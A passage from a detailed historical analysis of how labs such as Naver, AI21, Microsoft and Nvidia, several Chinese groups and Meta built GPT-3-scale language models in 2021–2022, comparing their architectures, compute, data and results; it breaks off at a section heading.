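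## AI21's Jurassic-1, Naver's HyperCLOVA and Megatron-Turing NLG

Some companies without Google's advantages also reached GPT-3's scale in 2021. Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, presented HyperCLOVA in May. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up with about 60 employees, released Jurassic-1 in August. Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia followed in October with Megatron-Turing NLG, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. All these developers had read the GPT-3 paper, trained on Nvidia's chips and used training software that anyone could download.

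### HyperCLOVA

Naver announced HyperCLOVA on 25 May 2021, three days short of a year after the GPT-3 paper came out. Cottier identifies it as the first GPT-3-like model made public after GPT-3, since DeepMind was still keeping Gopher private. He thinks a year is more than enough time to develop such a model, so the gap suggests that the projects announced in 2021 began after May 2020.

Naver's own dates fit this. The company switched on a new supercomputer in October 2020, and Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a promotional account on a European Commission website, dates Naver's heavy investment in very large models to the same autumn. By 6 May 2021, Naver was using a large Korean model to correct and suggest search queries. But it must have ordered the supercomputer earlier, possibly before GPT-3 became famous, so the purchase alone does not show what prompted the project.

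In the announcement, Naver compared HyperCLOVA's 204 billion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion and promised "AI sovereignty" for Korea, meaning independence from foreign companies whose models work mostly in English or Chinese. Naver had its own reason to want a large language model, but that reason did not determine the design. In the research paper that followed, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) call their model a "Korean variant of 82B GPT-3". They trained eight sizes. The six smallest have the same number of layers as versions of GPT-3 and nearly the same width. For the other two, with 39 and 82 billion parameters, the team chose settings between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, because OpenAI had tested nothing in between.

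The paper gives no results for the 204-billion-parameter model. Most of its tests use versions trained on 150 billion tokens. Training the largest of these took 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips and, by the usual formula, needed 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than Cottier's minimum of 10^23. Naver also trained the same model on 300 billion tokens for its own products, which would have taken about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half of GPT-3's compute. With this longer run, HyperCLOVA meets Cottier's definition, but judging by the published details, it was a smaller project than the announcement suggested.

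Naver's clearest contribution was to train a model mostly on Korean. By character count, less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean. Naver gathered 562 billion tokens, 97% of them Korean by its own figures. Nearly half came from blogs, and much of the rest from online communities, news, comments and a question-and-answer site. A foreign rival would have struggled to assemble the same collection, because Naver ran many of the services where people had written the text.

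Korean also needed a different way of cutting text into tokens. GPT-3's tokeniser starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merges sequences that often occur together. A Korean character takes up three bytes, and Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so the merged pieces can cut across the parts of a word that carry meaning. Naver first split each sentence into its smallest meaningful parts with a separate program and only then applied the byte method. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with three tokenisers:

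| Test | Naver's method | Bytes alone | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, exact answers | 55.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sorting news headlines by topic | 58.7 | 48.3 | 23.9 |
| Translation, English to Korean | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Translation, Korean to English | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The character method did worst partly because it had no token for some rare characters. One of these is the third character in the Korean word for "project", so a model using it could not interpret headlines containing that word. Naver's method helped most with headlines and reading, but made translation into English slightly worse.

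With worked examples in the prompt, HyperCLOVA's 82-billion-parameter model correctly classified 88.2% of film reviews as positive or negative. BERT, an older and far smaller Google model, reached 89.7% after fine-tuning on that task. HyperCLOVA also came close to a fine-tuned model on reading questions, but it was far behind in Korean-to-English translation, scoring 10 points to the fine-tuned model's 40. Kim and colleagues suspect it was trained on too little English.

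Naver's researchers also tried p-tuning, a recent method from other researchers that OpenAI's paper had not covered. The developer trains a short set of numbers that goes into the model with the input, replacing written instructions, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. This raised the 39-billion-parameter model's score on film reviews from 88% to 93%, above the best fine-tuned rival in the comparison. The data, the tokeniser and these experiments made HyperCLOVA more than a Korean version of GPT-3, but Naver acknowledged that the central idea, a very large model that learns tasks from its prompt, came from OpenAI.

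### Jurassic-1

AI21 followed GPT-3 even more closely. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021), the company's white paper, describes two baseline models "inspired by OpenAI's pioneering work on GPT-3". They have 178 billion and 7.5 billion parameters, to match two of OpenAI's sizes. The team trained on 300 billion tokens, took its learning rates and batch sizes from the GPT-3 paper, and partly tried to reproduce OpenAI's mixture of text. The work used more than 800 chips for many months.

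AI21 made its own choice about the network's shape. With a fixed number of parameters, a developer can build more layers or wider ones. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the choice hardly mattered beyond six layers.

In June 2020, a few weeks after the GPT-3 paper, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem disputed this in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies et al., 2020). They analysed how well a simplified transformer could relate different parts of its input to each other. At first, each added layer increases this ability enormously. But the network's width soon limits the gain, and beyond a threshold, extra depth helps no more than extra width. The threshold rises only with the logarithm of the width, so a network has to become much wider before it can make good use of a few more layers.

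Experiments with networks of 6 to 48 layers supported the theory, and some deep networks did worse than shallower, wider ones of the same size. Levine and colleagues extrapolated from these results and judged that GPT-3 was too deep and most of OpenAI's smaller versions too shallow.

| | Layers | Numbers per token in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 |
| Best shape for 175 billion parameters, by the theory | 80 | 13,500 |
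| Jurassic-1 | 76 | 13,824 |

Lieber and colleagues chose 76 layers instead of 80 because the network had to divide evenly among the chips. By the standard approximation, Jurassic-1's layers hold as many parameters as GPT-3's:

12 × 76 × 13,824² ≈ 174 billion

Nearly all of Jurassic-1's extra parameters are in the table for its larger vocabulary, which takes up 3.6 billion.

The wider network generated text up to 23% faster than GPT-3's design on the same hardware, because a chip can do the calculations within a layer at the same time but must process the layers in order. AI21 did not report training a 96-layer version on the same data, and Jurassic-1 also differs from GPT-3 in its vocabulary and training text, so it is unknown whether the wider network also learned better.

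The theory came from people with ties to AI21. Both papers list Or Sharir as an author, and Amnon Shashua, another of Levine's co-authors, had co-founded the company. The theory was original, although it started from OpenAI's published experiments and used GPT-3 as its main example.

The larger vocabulary was AI21's other departure. GPT-3 has about 50,000 different tokens and Jurassic-1 about 256,000, including whole phrases such as "National Public Radio". On samples of English text, GPT-3's tokeniser needs an average of 0.227 tokens per byte and Jurassic-1's needs 0.163. For an article of 10,000 bytes, or roughly 10,000 letters and spaces, this gives:

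GPT-3: 10,000 × 0.227 = 2,270 tokens

Jurassic-1: 10,000 × 0.163 = 1,630 tokens

The article is too long for GPT-3 but fits easily into Jurassic-1, although both models can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once. A user can therefore put more worked examples into a Jurassic-1 prompt. In tests with the smaller Jurassic-1 model, using more examples than GPT-3 could fit improved accuracy on two sorting tasks. The saving in tokens also affects comparisons of training data. At these rates, 300 billion tokens represent about 1.3 trillion bytes of English for GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion for Jurassic-1, so the two models did not learn from the same amount of text.

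AI21 compared Jurassic-1 with GPT-3 by running its own tests on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. Without examples in the prompt, both models averaged 66.7% over ten tasks. GPT-3 was ahead on five, Jurassic-1 on three, and they tied on two. Jurassic-1 led by five points on one test of just 277 questions, and without that test GPT-3's average would be slightly higher.

Jurassic-1 predicted text better than GPT-3 on 16 of 19 collections, nearly all of them from the Pile, a public dataset. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that AI21 later confirmed privately that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile. Because Jurassic-1 had trained on these kinds of text, its lead is weak evidence for the new design.

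In Globes' *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*, AI21's co-chief executive, Yoav Shoham, said that the company was "proud to have equaled" GPT-3 and was better in certain areas. He did not present Jurassic-1 as a separate discovery. The model is follow-up work to GPT-3, with an original tokeniser and an untested improvement to the network's ratio of depth to width.

### How to train a model that no chip can hold

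A developer who had copied every setting in the GPT-3 paper would still have had to spread the model over hundreds of chips. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that training GPT-3 on a single Nvidia V100 chip would take about 288 years. Memory is an even more basic obstacle. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) calculate that each parameter needs 20 bytes during training, which hold the parameter, its latest correction and the training procedure's records. At that rate, 530 billion parameters take up 10.6 terabytes. The team's largest chips held 80 gigabytes each, so they needed at least 133 chips just for storage.

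Engineers combine three ways of dividing the work.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of a batch of text. The copies then combine their corrections to the model's weights so that they stay identical. This saves time but not memory, since each copy contains the whole model.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a layer. In one part of each layer, the network multiplies the numbers that represent the text, X, by a matrix of parameters, A. It then applies a simple function, f, to each result and multiplies by a second matrix, B. Two chips can share this if one takes half the columns of A and the matching rows of B, and the other takes the rest:

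f(X × A) × B = f(X × A_1) × B_1 + f(X × A_2) × B_2

Each chip computes one term, and the two only have to add their results at the end. But they must do this in every layer for every batch, so tensor parallelism works well only between chips with very fast connections, usually in the same server.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. The batch goes through in small portions, so that later layers can work on one portion while earlier layers start on the next. Some stations stand idle while the line fills and empties. With M portions and P stages, the share of time spent working is:

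M / (M + P − 1)

Smith and colleagues used all three methods for Megatron-Turing NLG. They split each layer among the eight chips of a server and divided the 105 layers into 35 stages of three, so one copy of the model occupied 8 × 35 = 280 chips, and 2,240 chips could run eight copies. Each training step covered 1,920 passages, or 240 per copy. If these entered the first stage one at a time, each chip was busy for 240 / 274, or 88%, of the time.

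Adding chips makes this worse. With 3,360 chips there are 12 copies, but each gets only 160 passages, so the share falls to 82%. In practice, the speed per chip fell from 126 to 113 trillion operations a second. A larger batch would keep the line full for longer, but a batch that is too large harms learning.

### Megatron-Turing NLG

At the speeds Smith and colleagues measured, training Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion tokens would take between 35 and 48 days, depending on the number of chips. The project has a stronger claim to independent origins than HyperCLOVA or Jurassic-1. Its makers presented it as the successor to Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which both came out before GPT-3. Microsoft had already combined its own DeepSpeed software with Nvidia's Megatron to train Turing-NLG, according to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language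 Model*.

The design of Megatron-Turing NLG depended on OpenAI's results. Smith and colleagues chose its learning rate by extrapolating from the sizes and learning rates of the GPT-3 models. They filtered web pages by their similarity to trusted text, much as OpenAI had, and took the number of examples in their test prompts from the GPT-3 paper. They also cited GPT-3's few-shot results as a reason to build larger models.

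Rewon Child, who had helped write OpenAI's scaling-law and GPT-3 papers, appears as an Nvidia employee on the 2022 Megatron-Turing NLG paper. The October 2021 announcement, Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, does not list Child as a contributor, so it is unclear whether Child influenced the design or joined later. Microsoft had also supplied the computers for GPT-3, but there is no public evidence that this gave its researchers access to OpenAI's training methods.

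The results were better than GPT-3's, but mostly by small margins:

| Test, with examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| Reading, high-school level | 46.8% | 47.9% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 77.7% | 78.9% |

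Microsoft and Nvidia presented the small amount of training text as a strength in their announcement, because it seemed to show that larger models learn faster. Five months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed it was a weakness. The team may have planned to use more text. It set the learning rate to fall gradually over 340 billion tokens, about as many as it had collected, but reported training on 270 billion. If the team originally planned to use 340 billion, the final figure is weaker evidence than it first appears that Microsoft and Nvidia copied OpenAI's 300 billion.

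### Software the laboratories shared

Since OpenAI had kept GPT-3's training software to itself, other laboratories used tools from Nvidia and Microsoft. *Megatron-LM* (2019) introduced Nvidia's version of tensor parallelism. Nvidia used it to train a model of the same name on 512 chips and published the code. In April 2021 Narayanan and colleagues added a way to combine all three kinds of parallelism, and ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52% of their theoretical speed. They said they hoped the open code would help other groups train large models.

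Microsoft's DeepSpeed provided pipeline and data parallelism for Megatron-Turing NLG, while Megatron-LM split the layers. DeepSpeed can also spread the training procedure's records across the chips, so that each copy of the model needs less memory. The developers' own papers and Cottier's research show how widely the tools spread:

| Model | Developer | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|
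| HyperCLOVA | Naver | Yes | No known use |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 | Yes | Yes |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a volunteer group | Yes | Yes |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Yes | No known use |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | Yes | Yes |

Megatron's code is still in use. The current version includes an implementation of *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training trillion-parameter models.

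It is harder to judge how much the tools helped. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 told Shevlane that, with Megatron and enough money, a high-school student could do it. Cottier thinks this was also largely true of GPT-3 after the 2021 additions. The developers' experience suggests the work was harder than that. AI21 had to write its own fixes on top of both packages for numerical errors, parts of the network that stopped contributing, and failing hardware. Sid Black, who led the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the tools were frustrating and slow to extend, but was glad to have them and found Megatron "really fast".

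The software also did not reduce the need for money. Cottier estimates that each developer of a GPT-3-like model needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. AI21 had raised $35 million in total when it launched Jurassic-1, so training the model may have used a substantial part of its funds.

Shared code cannot explain why these models resemble GPT-3, because Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed let developers choose the number of layers, the learning rate and the amount of training text. Naver and AI21 took most of those settings from OpenAI's paper. The tools depended much less on GPT-3, since Nvidia and Microsoft had built and combined them before it came out. But Nvidia had first used Megatron to enlarge GPT-2's design, so this engineering also started from a model OpenAI had published.

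## Wu Dao, PanGu-alpha and other Chinese models

Between April 2021 and August 2022, Chinese developers announced at least four dense language models with more than 100 billion parameters and several sparse ones with over a trillion. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, by the political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023), examines 26 large Chinese models and draws on interviews with researchers at leading laboratories, including some who built the models. The table lists the main language models and CPM, a much smaller forerunner. BAAI is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute sponsored by China's science ministry and the city of Beijing.

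| Model | Announced | Developers | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | December 2020 | BAAI, Tsinghua University | 2.6 billion | 6.5 × 10^20 |
| Wu Dao 1.0 | March 2021 | BAAI, Tsinghua and others | up to 11.3 billion | – |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University, Recurrent AI | 207 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 (uncertain) |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | BAAI, Tsinghua, Alibaba and others | 1.75 trillion (sparse) | not published |
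| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 (uncertain) |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua, Zhipu AI | 130 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |

GLM-130B finished training on 3 July 2022. PanGu-α's training data includes web pages from December 2020, so its main run probably took place between then and late April 2021. For the other models, the announcement date is only the latest possible date for training.

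Nothing suggests that BAAI, the group behind Wu Dao, was close to a model like GPT-3 when GPT-3 came out in May 2020. Six months later, BAAI and Tsinghua had CPM, which they had trained for two weeks on 64 Nvidia chips, using about 1/480 of GPT-3's compute. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which came out before GPT-3, was more than six times as large as CPM.

### Wu Dao 2.0 and its 1.75 trillion parameters

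BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0 at a forum in Beijing on 1 June 2021 as the largest model in the world. It had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that it had broken the record set by Google's Switch Transformer. Du's *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (2021) reported that senior people at the academy believed they were in a race.

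*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same Tsinghua group, explains that the 1.75 trillion parameters belong to a sparse model with 480 experts. As with Google's sparse models, the total is a poor measure of the training compute.

Two of the people who built Wu Dao described the work in an interview with Zeta Alpha (2021). Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, thought that enlarging a model was one of the simplest ways to improve it, and that using a mixture of experts could bring it to trillions of parameters. But the only suitable training system was Google's, which depended on Google's own chips and software. The team therefore wrote FastMoE, a system for ordinary graphics chips and PyTorch, the software most researchers used. Each token in a batch can go to a different expert, which scatters the calculations. FastMoE groups the tokens going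 to the same expert and processes them together, which was up to 47 times faster than processing them one by one.

Jiaao He, the doctoral student who wrote much of FastMoE, joined Wu Dao in late 2020. By then GPT-3 was famous, but the sparse design came from Google. Tang called FastMoE an "alternative implementation" of that design and said it still lacked GShard's tools for spreading tokens evenly among experts. Tang also cautioned that more parameters did not guarantee a better model, and Jiaao He said the general ability of such models was still unclear.

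Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* describes a model that handles both text and images, in Chinese, English and other languages. BAAI had also assembled WuDaoCorpora, a text collection with 2.3 terabytes of Chinese and 300 gigabytes of English. But Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so there is no reliable way to estimate its compute or compare it with GPT-3.

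Ding and Xiao also found that reporters had mistaken a family of models for a single one that could do everything from writing to predicting protein structures. The family included CPM-2, a language model with an 11-billion-parameter dense version and a 198-billion-parameter sparse one, and CogView, which generates images. Both models had their own papers, and the FastMoE code was public. BAAI said that Wu Dao 2.0 had set records on nine international tests, but Ding and Xiao warn that differences in how the testers wrote the prompts may make some comparisons with GPT-3 unfair.

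Their study also covers M6-10T, a sparse model that Alibaba announced in October 2021. It has 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, but they estimate that training it took 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fifty-seventh of GPT-3's compute. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern called the samples from Wu Dao and PanGu generally "underwhelming" and suspected that much of the Chinese work on sparse models was worthless. Gwern was judging as an outsider, and acknowledged that language and secrecy made the research hard to assess.

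### PanGu-α

PanGu-α was a much more direct response to GPT-3. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) call GPT-3 "revolutionary" for practical uses and say they built a Chinese counterpart because people could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service and most of its training text was English. They chose a dense model that predicts the next token, "inspired by GPT-3 and our preliminary experiments". They also followed OpenAI in training a classifier to filter out poor web pages and in testing their models with few or no examples in the prompt. PanGu-α's two smaller versions, with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, have the same number of layers as OpenAI's models of similar size and nearly the same width.

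The network's one addition is a layer at the top that uses the position of the next token to help predict it. The largest collections of Chinese text the team knew of held about 300 gigabytes, so it gathered 80 terabytes of raw material and reduced it to 1.1 terabytes. It removed pages with too little Chinese, advertisements, near-duplicates, and any document that contained more than three of 724 "sensitive" words.

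PanGu-α differed from GPT-3 most in the hardware and software used to train it. The team used 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips and MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to software such as PyTorch. They divided the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four and split each stage among eight chips, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips and the cluster held 16 copies. Other companies had already published these ways of dividing a model, but the team made them work on chips that Megatron and DeepSpeed had not been written for. Only three of the 26 models that Ding and Xiao studied were explicitly trained without Nvidia's chips.

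According to Ding and Xiao, the team stopped training the largest version after 40 billion tokens. By the usual formula, its compute was:

6 × (207 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^9) ≈ 5.0 × 10^22

PanGu-α used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and half of Cottier's minimum for a GPT-3-like model, although it has more parameters than GPT-3. The team trained it on only 0.2 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. By DeepMind's later rule, the best model for this much compute would have had about 20 billion parameters. Cottier therefore judged PanGu-α undertrained and thought the team had run out of time or money, or hit a technical problem it could not fix. Zeng, Ren and colleagues also call their models "still under-trained", because the loss was still falling when they stopped.

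However, the training settings in their own paper do not fit a total of 40 billion tokens. They list 130,000 steps with 2,048 passages each and another 130,000 with 1,024, and each passage has 1,024 tokens:

130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens

This would mean about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3 used. The settings could be for a planned run that the team cut short. But the batch size halves partway through, which matches the team's report that it switched to half the chips partway through to free the rest for other experiments. If the higher figure is right, PanGu-α was the first GPT-3-like model to appear after GPT-3, a month before Naver's HyperCLOVA. Only Ding and Xiao's figure supports Cottier's verdict, and the contradiction remains unresolved.

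The PanGu-α team ran its Chinese-language tests on the two smaller versions of the model. It reported that the largest version predicted text better than the smaller ones, and it published samples of that version's writing. The team judged about 90% of the poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable. PanGu-α shows that a Chinese group could run a model of this size on Chinese chips within a year of GPT-3, but the published results do not show that the model was as capable as GPT-3.

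### Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Inspur, a maker of servers, announced Yuan 1.0 five months after HyperCLOVA. The makers report in *Yuan 1.0* (2021) that they used 2,128 graphics chips and five terabytes of Chinese text, which they had filtered from 850. They put the compute at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days. One such unit is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations:

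4,095 × (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This slightly exceeds GPT-3's total, a comparison Inspur's researchers made themselves. By this measure, Yuan 1.0 was the first Chinese model that clearly matched GPT-3's scale, 17 months after OpenAI's paper.

The Inspur team also compared its models with a variant that processes the prompt in both directions before generating text. The variant did better after fine-tuning, but ordinary next-token prediction did better when the model was given no examples. These results gave the team some reason to prefer next-token prediction, which was OpenAI's approach. *YUAN 2.0* (2023), the paper on the next version, describes the first version's architecture as similar to GPT-3's and attributes its weakness in code and calculation to training text that contained little of either.

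Baidu had the longest history in this field of any Chinese company. It had published the 2017 study of how error falls with more data, and its ERNIE series of language models dates from 2019. Yet ERNIE 3.0, announced in July 2021, had only 10 billion parameters. ERNIE 3.0 Titan followed five months later with 260 billion. Baidu had its own research programme before GPT-3, but it did not build a model as large as GPT-3 until long afterwards.

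The compute used to train Titan is uncertain. In their text, Ding and Xiao report about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, based on the developers' estimate of 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips. This is 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the same as for GPT-3. Their list of models gives 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seventh as much. The higher figure implies about 200 billion training tokens and the lower one only 27 billion, so Titan either meets Cottier's minimum easily or falls well short of it.

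### GLM-130B and filling in blanks

GLM-130B is the best evidence for a separate Chinese technical line, because its makers changed the training task. It learns by blank infilling, in which the training program removes stretches of text and the model has to restore them. Suppose the sentence is "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon" and the program replaces "leaves the harbour" with a single blank. The model fills in the missing words one at a time, using both "The ferry" and "at noon" as context. GPT-3 would have to predict "leaves" from "The ferry" alone.

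In 30% of the training passages, the blanks were short and made up 15% of the text. In the other 70%, the program kept the beginning of the passage and removed everything after it. The model had to continue the text, much as GPT-3 does, except that it could read the beginning in both directions. The method combines the approach of Google's BERT and T5, which learn by restoring missing text, with that of the GPT models. Another 5% of the training tokens came from 74 sets of solved tasks with written instructions.

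Zeng, Liu and colleagues used English and Chinese text in roughly equal amounts, 400 billion tokens in all. With 130 billion parameters, this took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly the same as GPT-3. The results are therefore a rough test of whether the different method made a better model:

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), no examples | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (57 exams), five examples | 44.8% | 43.9% |
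| BIG-bench-lite (24 tasks), no examples | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite, one example | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 15.1 | 13.2 |

The new method does seem to explain GLM-130B's lead on LAMBADA, since the model's score was comparable to GPT-3's when the team made it read in one direction only. Its large lead on BIG-bench-lite without examples is harder to interpret, because its training on written instructions may have caused some of it. That lead also shrinks quickly as the prompt includes more examples. Three examples raised GLM-130B's score by less than two points and GPT-3's by nearly nine. GLM-130B was therefore better at tasks without examples but worse at learning from examples in its prompt, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. On MMLU, the two models were almost level.

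Rethink Priorities judged that GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3 overall. GLM-130B also beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which has twice as many parameters, on 12 Chinese tests.

The origins of GLM-130B are well documented, because the team published the project's history and training notes. The team conceived the model at a meeting in December 2021. In the history, it calls GPT-3 "the pioneer for this effort" and gives much the same motives as the PanGu-α team. It began by studying what was public about GPT-3 and Gopher, and found little about their training. It took the width of each layer, 12,288 numbers, directly from GPT-3.

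The team chose the total size so that anyone with a server of eight 40-gigabyte chips could run the model. At two bytes per parameter, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which fits on such a server. A model of GPT-3's size would need 350 gigabytes and would not fit. The team later compressed the parameters to a quarter of their original size with almost no loss of quality.

The GLM-130B team had to solve unstable training largely for itself, and more than 30 trial runs failed. The team found that a collapse usually followed a sudden jump in the corrections to the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, and that cutting those corrections to a tenth of their size prevented most failures. The technique came from CogView, the image model in the Wu Dao family. Earlier work in Beijing therefore contributed to GLM-130B, although the goal came from GPT-3.

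DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published only weeks before training began in May 2022, also influenced GLM-130B. The team cites it as a reason to train on as many tokens as possible during its 60 days on the machines. The model was trained on about three tokens per parameter, nearly twice GPT-3's ratio. By the classification used for the other cases, GLM-130B is follow-up work with an unusual training method, because its makers openly set out to match GPT-3.

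### State laboratories and work begun before GPT-3

The strongest evidence of an independent Chinese effort is that the laboratories behind many of the models were founded before GPT-3. According to Ding and Xiao, three government-sponsored laboratories brought together much of the money, machines and staff for these models. Zhejiang Lab was founded in September 2017, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen in March 2018 and BAAI in November 2018. They funded or built many of the models directly, whereas the Chinese government had usually supported research through grants from its National Natural Science Foundation.

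They also had high-level political support before OpenAI's result. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* reports that a vice-minister of science, a vice-mayor of Beijing and Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, all spoke at BAAI's 2019 conference. But a commitment to AI in general is weak evidence of a plan for very large language models. BAAI had existed for 18 months when GPT-3 came out, and its first large language model came half a year later and was far smaller.

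It is unclear how much of the work the state laboratories did themselves. Cottier believed that governments had contributed only funding to PanGu-α. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* describes a joint team, "headed by" the laboratory, that trained the model entirely on the laboratory's Cloud Brain II computer. Gao's slides on *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System* also present PanGu as one of the laboratory's models, while Ding and Xiao usually call it Huawei's. Each partner had a reason to claim the credit. Still, Peng Cheng provided the computer and said it led the team, so it was probably more than a sponsor.

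State support was not automatic either. The GLM-130B team could at first find no organisation willing to fund such a large model and let the team give it away. It tested its software on several kinds of borrowed hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips and a Sunway supercomputer. Then, in April 2022, Zhipu AI, a start-up where some of the team had interned, offered 768 Nvidia chips. The paper also acknowledges support from the National Natural Science Foundation.

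Ding and Xiao describe strong "technonationalism", which treats these models as a measure of national ability. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, and one BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". Huawei and Baidu advertised their use of Chinese chips and software. Technonationalism and the lack of access to GPT-3 explain why Chinese developers would want their own models even when they had no new design in mind. The reaction to the restrictions also counts against independence, because people who felt shut out of GPT-3 must already have heard of it.

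### How the Chinese models look in hindsight

According to Digitimes, Yu, the executive now in charge of Huawei's PanGu models, said at the company's 2026 developer conference that the models had started with a first-mover advantage but later underperformed. Yu was comparing PanGu with its Chinese competitors, so Yu was not claiming that Huawei had the idea before or at the same time as OpenAI.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks from the United States that hit Chinese developers in late 2022: export controls on the most powerful chips in October, and ChatGPT in November. By then at least two Chinese groups had trained models with as much compute as GPT-3. ChatGPT still came as a shock, which suggests that these groups had matched GPT-3's scale but not what OpenAI had since learned to do with such a model.

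The sparse approach has done better than Wu Dao 2.0's reputation suggests. The leading Chinese models in Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* are mostly sparse, and some are larger than Wu Dao. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them on each token. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has continued its GLM series, and GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters per token. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern points out that the sparse models of 2025 barely resemble those of 2021, because they combine many small experts with a part that every token uses.

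## Meta's OPT and the open attempts to reproduce GPT-3

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model built to resemble GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues write in *OPT* (2022) that they wanted to match GPT-3's sizes and performance, whereas other developers had tried to surpass GPT-3 or adapt it to another language. OPT-175B is therefore not an independent discovery, but it is the best evidence of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Two groups without a large company behind them, EleutherAI and BigScience, were working on open models over the same period.

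### A copy for other researchers

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the model's weights. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that such restrictions made it harder for outsiders to study how these models work and to correct their biases. Meta let anyone download the smaller versions of OPT and gave researchers the largest on request, for non-commercial use. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported that within three months the company had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 organisations, about 300 of them universities, in 49 countries.

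OPT's largest model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the same as GPT-3. Seven of the nine sizes that Meta trained match sizes in OpenAI's paper. Zhang and colleagues followed OpenAI's settings partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. They scheduled the learning rate to fall over 300 billion tokens, the length of GPT-3's training, but their peak learning rate of 0.00012 was twice the published value for GPT-3.

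Meta could not copy GPT-3's training text because OpenAI had not released it, so the team combined public sources: books, stories and news that Meta had gathered for an earlier model, parts of the Pile (EleutherAI's open collection), and conversations from Reddit. From each Reddit thread it kept only the longest chain of replies, which removed about two thirds of the Reddit text. It also left out parts of the Pile that had made training unstable in a trial model with 1.3 billion parameters. The final collection held about 180 billion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for OpenAI, so a training run of 300 billion tokens would go through Meta's collection 1.7 times on average.

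### Two months of training

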